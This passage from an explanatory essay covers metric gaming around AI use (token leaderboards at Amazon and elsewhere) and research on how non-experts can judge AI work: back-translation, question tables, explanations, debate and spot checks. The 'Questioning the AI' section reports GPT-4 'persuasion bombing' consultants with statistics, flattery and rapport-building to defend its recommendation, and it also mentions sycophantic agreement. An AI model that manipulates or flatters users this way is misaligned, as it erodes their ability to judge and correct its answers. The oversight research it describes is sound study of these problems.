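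Expertise could even make some distortion worse. A programmer whose bonus depends on passing tests knows how to write tests that can't fail, and the oven manager doesn't. Specialists are probably better at cheating and non-specialists more prone to sincere mistakes, so expertise could increase or reduce the total distortion. An experiment could settle this by giving both groups the same task, scoring them on the same measure, paying a random half of each group according to their scores, and having independent experts judge the work. If pay widened the gap between score and quality more among the non-specialists, poor understanding would be making the distortion worse.

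### Token counts as a target

In 2026 several technology companies gave their staff a measure that was very easy to raise. According to Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against 'tokenmaxxing'*, Meta, Amazon and Uber all had internal leaderboards that showed how many tokens employees used. People called running up the count "tokenmaxxing", and for a while it was a source of pride. In March Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer on $500,000 a year didn't spend at least $250,000 on tokens. Nvidia gains when people use more tokens, because it sells the chips that run much of the world's AI.

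Amazon is the best documented case. PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* cites a Financial Times report of 12 May that staff were automating nonessential tasks. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and earlier in the year it had begun to track token use on leaderboards. An in-house tool called MeshClaw let employees create agents that could sort their email or release code. One employee told the Financial Times that some people used it only "to maximise their token usage". Meta employees did similar things.

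Amazon said it did not use the numbers in performance reviews. Another employee disagreed and said managers were looking at them. Ragan's *Amazon's AI push runs into employee friction* describes a Guardian report of the same conflict, in which Amazon denied requiring staff to use AI but some workers said the company judged them on it.

Both sides may be right about different parts of Amazon. In 2025 the head of the division that makes Ring doorbells told staff who wanted a promotion to describe how they had used AI, but Fortune (2025) reports that the rule did not apply to the rest of the company. The incentive also depends on what employees believe. One worker told Big Technology that they feared ending up in Amazon's performance management system for writing documents without AI while teammates used it. Someone with that fear has a reason to inflate the count, whatever the official policy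 is.

The employees who described this to reporters were not surrogating, because someone who sets an agent to work on a pointless task to climb a leaderboard knows that the task is pointless. Doing this also took no special expertise, since anyone can leave an agent running. The accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they can't show how common the practice was. Amazon evidently took it seriously, because it closed a leaderboard in May after finding that employees were gaming it.

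In September Amazon sent its software engineers a memo, which it published on 27 October. In it, Amazon called token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures of how teams use AI, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from 'tokenmaxxing' as AI usage drives up costs*. Amazon added that if an engineer's work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing". This advice is sensible and gives people a respectable reason to report a low number.

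But the memo also calls it appropriate to use these metrics, "with care and judgement", when thinking about one's career and the organisation's performance. This fits poorly with the earlier assurance that the numbers were not used in reviews. An ambitious engineer might reasonably decide to keep her count up in case it affects her review.

Amazon says it would rather measure long-term outcomes. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at the company, described a shorter-term measure to CNBC called "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to software in use. This output metric is clearly better than counting tokens, but if Amazon began to rank people by it, they could raise their scores by splitting one product into three launches.

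The fashion seems to have ended more because of cost than because of any theory of measurement. Uber said in May that it had spent its whole AI budget for 2026 by the end of April. Its chief operating officer found the spending "harder to justify" because the company couldn't connect it to better features or more productive developers.

### More code, but how much more software?

Uber's difficulty is not unusual. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

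This could happen without anyone gaming a count. AI may not speed up deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing it as much, and programmers still have to do all three. Downloads also depend on how many people want more software. But a firm that had always judged its programmers by their activity would now badly overestimate what they had gained, much as a reader overestimates a polished report that scores 3.

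Some of the extra code may also slow down later work. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. The projects with Cursor produced much more code at first, and a manager who looked only at the first month would have seen a great success, but the increase soon faded. Their code also became more complex and drew more warnings from software that scans for likely faults. Both changes lasted, and the researchers found that they contributed to the later slowdown.

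Asking programmers how much time AI saves them may not help. For a trial published in July 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

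These were specialists in their own code, so the mistake wasn't due to a lack of expertise. They misjudged time rather than quality, perhaps because waiting for an AI feels easier than working. No one had set them a target, so the trial isn't an example of Goodhart's law, but it shows that "hours saved", which many firms measure by asking staff, can have the wrong sign.

The slowdown may no longer hold. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR regards these results as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the largest savings.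 METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. The gap between how fast developers felt and how fast they were is the more durable finding, though METR measured it in only 16 people.

### Formulaic papers from a public dataset

Scientists also aim for a number, because how many papers they publish can affect whether they are hired or promoted. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Tulsi Suchak and colleagues examined papers based on NHANES, a large American survey that combines interviews with physical examinations. The data are free, tidy and easy to load into statistical software.

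A search found 341 papers that followed a simple formula, testing whether one factor, such as a vitamin level, goes with one disease. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024.

A formula like this can produce papers that add no knowledge. If 20 teams each test a factor that has nothing to do with depression, and each accepts a result that would occur by chance one time in 20, the probability that at least one team finds a link is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that finds one has a paper, and the others may publish nothing. When Suchak and colleagues corrected the findings of 28 of the papers on depression for the number of tests, only 13 remained statistically significant. Some papers also used only certain years or age groups without a good reason, which can happen when researchers try several versions of an analysis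 and keep the one that gives a significant result.

AI's role in the surge is plausible but unproven. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers, helped to produce it. They inferred this from the pattern and timing, and did not establish how any particular paper was written. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain the jump from about four papers a year to 33 in 2022. It could have helped with the much larger numbers that followed, since a language model can write both the analysis code and the text for such formulaic papers. The study also doesn't show what the people who wrote these papers believed. Some may have known that their results were worthless, while others may have thought that good research meant getting a significant result into a published paper.

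### Can a crude target still be useful?

None of this shows that firms should stop measuring. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply to Harris and Tayler among others, argues that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. Even the historian Jerry Muller, whose phrase "the tyranny of metrics" critics like to use, says he objects only to excessive and inappropriate measurement.

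The case for a crude usage target is strongest when a tool is new. People can't know whether AI would help with their work until they try it, and many will put that off because the first attempts are slow. Some uses turn out to be very valuable. Jacobs reports in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company's coding assistant cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours. This is the company's own figure for its own product, but if it is even roughly right, an engineer who never opened the assistant would have spent far longer than necessary on upgrades.

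A usage count is also more valid at the low end than at the high end. An engineer who has used no tokens has not tried the tool, while one who has used a billion may have done excellent work or left an agent running all night. A target such as "use it once a week" depends only on the low end, and one real question a week meets it. A leaderboard is a worse use of the count because it rewards the highest totals, which are the least informative.

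A hypothetical firm has 100 engineers, 40 of whom have never used AI. A weekly usage target gets 30 of them to try it, and ten find that it saves them two hours a week. If an hour is worth $100, the firm gains $2,000 a week. If each of the other 90 engineers wastes $15 a week on tokens to be seen using AI, the firm loses $1,350 and still comes out $650 ahead. If a leaderboard raises that waste to $50 each, the firm loses $4,500 and ends up $2,500 a week worse off than if it had set no target.

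The ten engineers will keep using AI after the firm drops the target, because it saves them time. The other 90 will no longer have a reason to waste tokens, so the firm gains most if it drops the target once everyone has had a fair chance to try the tool.

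## What helps people judge work beyond their skill?

Dropping a bad target removes one reason for people to distort their work, but it doesn't help the oven manager decide whether her Korean warranty is fit to send. Researchers have tested several aids for people in her position. Some make people better at telling good work from bad, but others only make them feel more certain. An aid that only reassured her would be worse than none, because she would skip the translator's $80 check more often without being any better able to judge the warranty.

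### Translating the text back

The manager can paste the Korean into a second translation program and read the English it produces. Many people already use this method, called **back-translation**, because it takes only a click or two. If her original says that the firm "may repair" a faulty oven and the returned text says that it "must replace" one, at least one of the two translations is wrong.

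But she can't tell which program made the error. The first may have mistranslated the warranty into Korean, or the second may have mistranslated good Korean back into English. Translating back can also hide an error. If the first program chose a Korean word for guaranteeing somebody's debt, the second might still turn it into "guarantee", the word she hoped to see.

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment with discouraging results. In it, 52 English speakers used machine translation to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, such as a hotel's box for special requests. They could reword their English and watch the translation change. On some forms they also saw a back-translation, suggested paraphrases, or highlighting on words the program might have got wrong. One person wrote "I teach my son English",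 which came out in Czech as teaching "my son the Englishman", and fixed it by adding the word "language". Another changed "has expired" to "is out of date" and made the translation worse.

Back-translation raised people's confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers did not rate the resulting translations significantly higher. The translations were already good, averaging 4.19 out of 5, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. But the correlation between people's confidence and translation quality was only 0.14, so they could hardly tell which translations were better.

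Back-translation looked more useful in a medical experiment, at least for the errors that matter most. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 65 doctors 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions. The doctors, none of whom knew Chinese, decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty-five saw a back-translation. The other 30 saw a **quality estimate**, which was a model's rating of whether the Chinese kept all, most or only some of the English meaning.

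Doctors with quality estimates made better decisions overall than they had without help, on a measure that rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident mistakes. Doctors with back-translations did not improve significantly on that measure, but they were much better than those with quality estimates at stopping dangerous errors. On a sentence about how to take two antibiotics, 94% of doctors with back-translations rightly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with quality estimates. On a sentence about draining a patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

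A likely reason is that a doctor who reads a garbled dose in English can see it is dangerous. If she reads only that the translation keeps "most of the meaning", she can't tell whether the missing part is the dose. The model also made mistakes. Bilingual doctors considered nine of the translations at least moderately risky, and the model had rated two of those as fully consistent with the original.

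The doctors with back-translations were worse than the others at accepting sound translations, perhaps because an awkward back-translation made good Chinese look bad. This would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately included many faulty sentences, but they cite an earlier study in which only 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese carried a risk of significant harm. With fewer faulty translations to catch, a larger share of the ones doctors rejected would be sound.

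### Asking both texts the same questions

Comparing two nearly identical pages of English is tedious, and the manager could easily miss a changed word. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a method that shows her where to look. A language model lists the facts in the original and writes questions about them. It then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the question is who pays to ship a faulty part, and the answer is "the seller" from the original but "the buyer" from the back-translation, she knows which clause to check.

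Ki and colleagues tested this on translations they had altered in known ways. They scored the word overlap between the two answers, where 1 means complete overlap. The average was 0.815 when they had only misspelled a word or two and 0.496 when they had changed the meaning. Because the questions come from the original, they may miss a promise that appears only in the translation.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, tested four aids on 73 Americans who knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined that they wanted to pass on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They saw 20 translations, ten that were safe to share and ten that needed review by a bilingual person first. They decided whether to share each translation, first without help and then with one of the aids. The figures below are percentages of all decisions.

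| Aid | Right in the end | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.39 |
| Language model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.39 |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 3.83 |

All the aids significantly improved people's decisions except highlighting, which marked words in the Spanish text that participants couldn't read. Question tables did significantly better than explanations, though their lead over back-translation could be due to chance. Question tables also did best on the measure that combines accuracy with confidence, so they did more than make people surer of themselves.

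Participants rated the explanations and the question tables equally helpful, but they abandoned a correct decision about 1.7 times as often after reading an explanation as after reading a table. A company that asked users only how helpful each aid was would have no reason to choose the tables, the better aid. Trust ratings slightly favored the tables, averaging 4.22 out of 5 compared with 4.11 for the explanations.

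These results probably overstate slightly how much the aids help. Ki and colleagues used translations in which a model had inserted specific errors, and kept those on which five bilingual annotators largely agreed, so there were few borderline cases. Even so, most groups were noticeably worse at recognising faulty translations than good ones. The examples were also short, with fewer than three questions each on average, while a full page of warranty terms might need dozens.

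### Explanations a reader can check

People often ask an AI to explain its answer, but in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations increased trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a more recent study of skin disease, people became more accurate but no better at judging the AI.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article by Zewe for MIT News, describes an experiment in which non-experts judged from pictures whether moles were cancerous, with and without an AI's prediction. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the areas that most affected the prediction, or an explanation written by a language model.

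The non-experts became more accurate with every version, mostly at recognising harmless moles. But they improved largely because they deferred to the AI. They deferred most when a language model explained the prediction, and found its explanations more convincing when these were vague. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had its help.

Suppose someone working alone classifies 60% of moles correctly. If she accepts every prediction of an AI that classifies 90% correctly, her accuracy rises by 30 percentage points, but she catches none of its mistakes. If the AI is right about an unusual kind of mole only half the time, she will be too. In the experiment, the people who did worst without AI deferred to it most. Deferring may have been their best choice, but it isn't a way to evaluate the AI's answers.

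Primary care doctors in the same study were much better than non-experts at recognising the AI's mistakes, and did best when they saw only its prediction. They had the harder task of listing the diseases that might explain a picture, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. Orson Xu, who led the research, thinks doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's against it, while non-experts use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

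Users also deferred more if they saw the AI's explanation before they could make their own diagnosis. The researchers suggest asking people to commit to a guess first. The oven manager could write down what she expects to affect sales before she opens the chatbot's sales forecast. She might then notice that the forecast leaves out a rival's price cut. She can't do the same with Korean, because she has no guess to write down.

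Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an AI's answer only if it lets them check the answer. Suppose a chatbot tells a manager that she can cancel a supplier's contract with 30 days' notice. An explanation that such terms are standard in the industry doesn't let her check her own contract, but a reference to clause 12 does. A formal proof in Lean is the extreme case, because a program checks every step.

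Their argument fits the results for translation fairly well. A question table gives the reader two English answers to compare, but if she gets a paragraph about the quality of the Spanish instead, she has to trust the model. Even when someone could in principle check an explanation, doing so may take too much work, or she may not know what to look for. In Virk and Liu's study, dividing the AI's analysis into steps clearly helped participants with only one of the flaws.

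A dermatologist can check more of an AI's explanation than a layperson can. If the explanation points to a known sign of melanoma, she can look at the picture of the mole and see whether the sign is there. Experiments with such explanations have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations made 116 clinicians more confident but no more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

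Most research on AI explanations doesn't test them on people. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review that found 37 studies applying explainable AI to images of skin cancer. Only three measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

### Questioning the AI

If the manager doubts an answer, she can tell the chatbot so and see how it responds. Consultants at BCG did this in a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, which Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. When they persisted, it apologised and complimented them but didn't change its recommendation. If they kept going, it used a wider range of arguments and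 did more to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Walsh puts the study's size at 72 consultants, who wrote 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. Both could be right, because Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, and they may have been part of a larger group of 244 who did the task.

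Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. A student might reasonably defend her analysis against a professor's, and a chatbot that defends a sound recommendation isn't doing anything wrong. Chatbots can also fail in the opposite way by agreeing with users too readily, which led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

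The manager needs a chatbot that is more likely to withdraw a wrong answer than a right one when she objects. Suppose 20 of its 100 answers are wrong, and when she objects to each answer, it withdraws 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. That means it withdraws six wrong answers and eight right ones, so 43% of the withdrawn answers were wrong. Of the 86 it defends, 14, or 16%, are wrong. A withdrawal is therefore a useful warning, but a defence should lower her estimate of the chance of a mistake only from 20% to 16%.

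Longer conversations don't seem to help much either. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to an AI model did better on difficult questions than people or the model did alone. They thought this might be because participants had cross-examined the model. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues went back to the transcripts. On factual questions, people who asked nothing did best, and those who got the right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who got the wrong one.

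People probably ask more about the questions they find hardest, so the extra turns may not have caused the mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This is a good way to get a high score, but only for someone who knows some of the answers.

The most useful questions are probably those that give the manager something to check outside the conversation, as Walsh also recommends. She could ask which clause a claim comes from. She could also hold back a fact and see whether the answer fits it, as one participant in Bean and colleagues' study did with symptoms. Or she could ask the same question in a new conversation. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, though agreement proves little. Asking an AI whether its own work was complete did not help the two novices who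 tried it in Ma and colleagues' study.

### Critique and debate

AI researchers worry about a larger version of the problem managers face when they judge work they couldn't do themselves. **Scalable oversight** is research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks beyond the supervisors' own ability, and much of it looks for ways to use AI to check AI work.

The simplest way to help people judge work beyond their skill is to ask a model to criticise it. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques of them. Critiques can especially help with omissions, which people rarely notice by themselves. If a critic claims that the Korean page leaves out the sixth numbered clause, the manager can count the clauses. But if it claims that a verb in clause 4 is too strong, she can't assess that without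 knowing Korean.

In a **debate**, two copies of a model argue in front of a judge about a question with two possible answers, such as whether the Korean text obliges the firm to replace an oven that it could repair. Each copy argues for one answer and replies to the other copy for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge chooses. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

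A good debate narrows a large question to a small one that the judge can settle. One debater might say that the verb in clause 4 means "must", and the other might produce a dictionary entry that gives "may". The manager could check the entry, although without the debate she would not have known which word to look up. But if the debaters disagreed about how Korean courts interpret the verb, she would have to choose between two confident lawyers without being able to check what either said.

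Two early experiments on debate were encouraging. Judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, and were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters were people in Julian Michael and colleagues' experiment (2023) and language models in Akbir Khan and colleagues' (2024). According to the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

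Consultancy is an easy method to beat, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time. A real chatbot, however, normally argues for its own best answer. If it is right 75% of the time, so is a judge who always agrees with it. A debate is then worthwhile only if judges do better than 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with any scalable oversight method than by always agreeing with a leading model.

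Recchia and colleagues tried two simple methods. In a first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Those who just talked to the model got 69% right. Others first read one argument for each answer, in a sort of debate without replies, and got 73% right, which was still below the model's score. According to the extended version, the arguments did help when the model was wrong, so they seem to have made some people more willing to disagree with it. A full debate, in which each side answers the other, might help more.

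Their main experiment had 106 freelancers in Britain each answer 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw answers by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and knew they were usually but not always right. They then researched each question online, without AI, for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours per person in total. Half of them also received six questions from the model to guide their research into each answer.

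People with this guidance got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. GPT-4 got 75% right, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers, without the 16 hours of work.

The research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to **confirmation bias**, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They also discuss **automation bias**, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Some participants wrote that they had concluded the AI was correct because they found nothing to contradict it.

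That reasoning is partly right. Suppose the AI has a 25% chance of being wrong, and research exposes one in five of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding no mistake should then lower that chance to 21%. But people who interpret evidence well should become less confident in wrong answers on average, because they sometimes find the mistake. The participants became more confident in wrong answers, though their confidence in right answers rose more, so they learned something from the research.

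The guidance was also rather poor. Specialists reviewed the questions suggested for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A newer model might suggest better ones. Recchia and colleagues say their results apply to these simple methods and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Paying a specialist to check a sample

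The manager can use most of these aids without a specialist. She can translate the page back, generate a question table, ask for an explanation, argue with the chatbot or stage a debate. Quality estimates, however, need work from specialists in advance. A bilingual physician had to judge 125 other sentences before Mehandru and colleagues could turn their model's scores into labels that doctors would understand.

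Testing whether an aid works also requires people who know the right answers. Ki and colleagues could not have shown that question tables helped with Spanish without their five bilingual annotators. The result may not hold for Korean, where back-translations may be less reliable, and the manager can't test this herself.

She can still pay the translator for a **spot check** of randomly chosen pages, as she might to test her software's scores. If a share p of all pages is faulty, the probability that a random sample of n pages contains at least one faulty page is

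1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of the pages are faulty, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one faulty page. The manager would need to sample 59 pages to raise the chance to 95%. The sample needed grows quickly as faults become rarer.

| Share of pages that are faulty | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

When an AI system fails on only a small share of its work, a specialist who wants to find out how often it fails must read a sample of roughly three divided by that share. The specialist therefore has to read more work when the system is better.

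The table's figures also depend on the specialist never missing a fault. If the translator catches only four out of five, a 5% fault rate looks to her like 4%, and the manager needs 74 checks instead of 59. The manager needs fewer checks if the batch is small. If exactly five pages in a batch of 100 are faulty, a random sample of 45 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The sample of pages sent for checking has to be random. If staff choose the pages, they may choose the ones they are proud of, and the fault rate will look too low. Even a random sample shows only how often the AI goes wrong, not which unchecked pages are bad.

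The manager can get more from the translator by combining the spot check with one of the cheaper aids, such as question tables. Suppose five of the 100 pages are faulty, and the tables show a mismatch on 20 pages, including three of the five. If the translator checks those 20, he can find three faulty pages, compared with an average of one in a random 20. But the manager still needs him to check some of the other 80 pages at random to learn what the tables miss. If he checks 20 of those, he has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two remaining faulty pages.

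The translator can also explain what went wrong. If two of the faulty pages misstate who pays for spare parts, the manager can add a question about spare parts to every later table and compare the answers without knowing any Korean.
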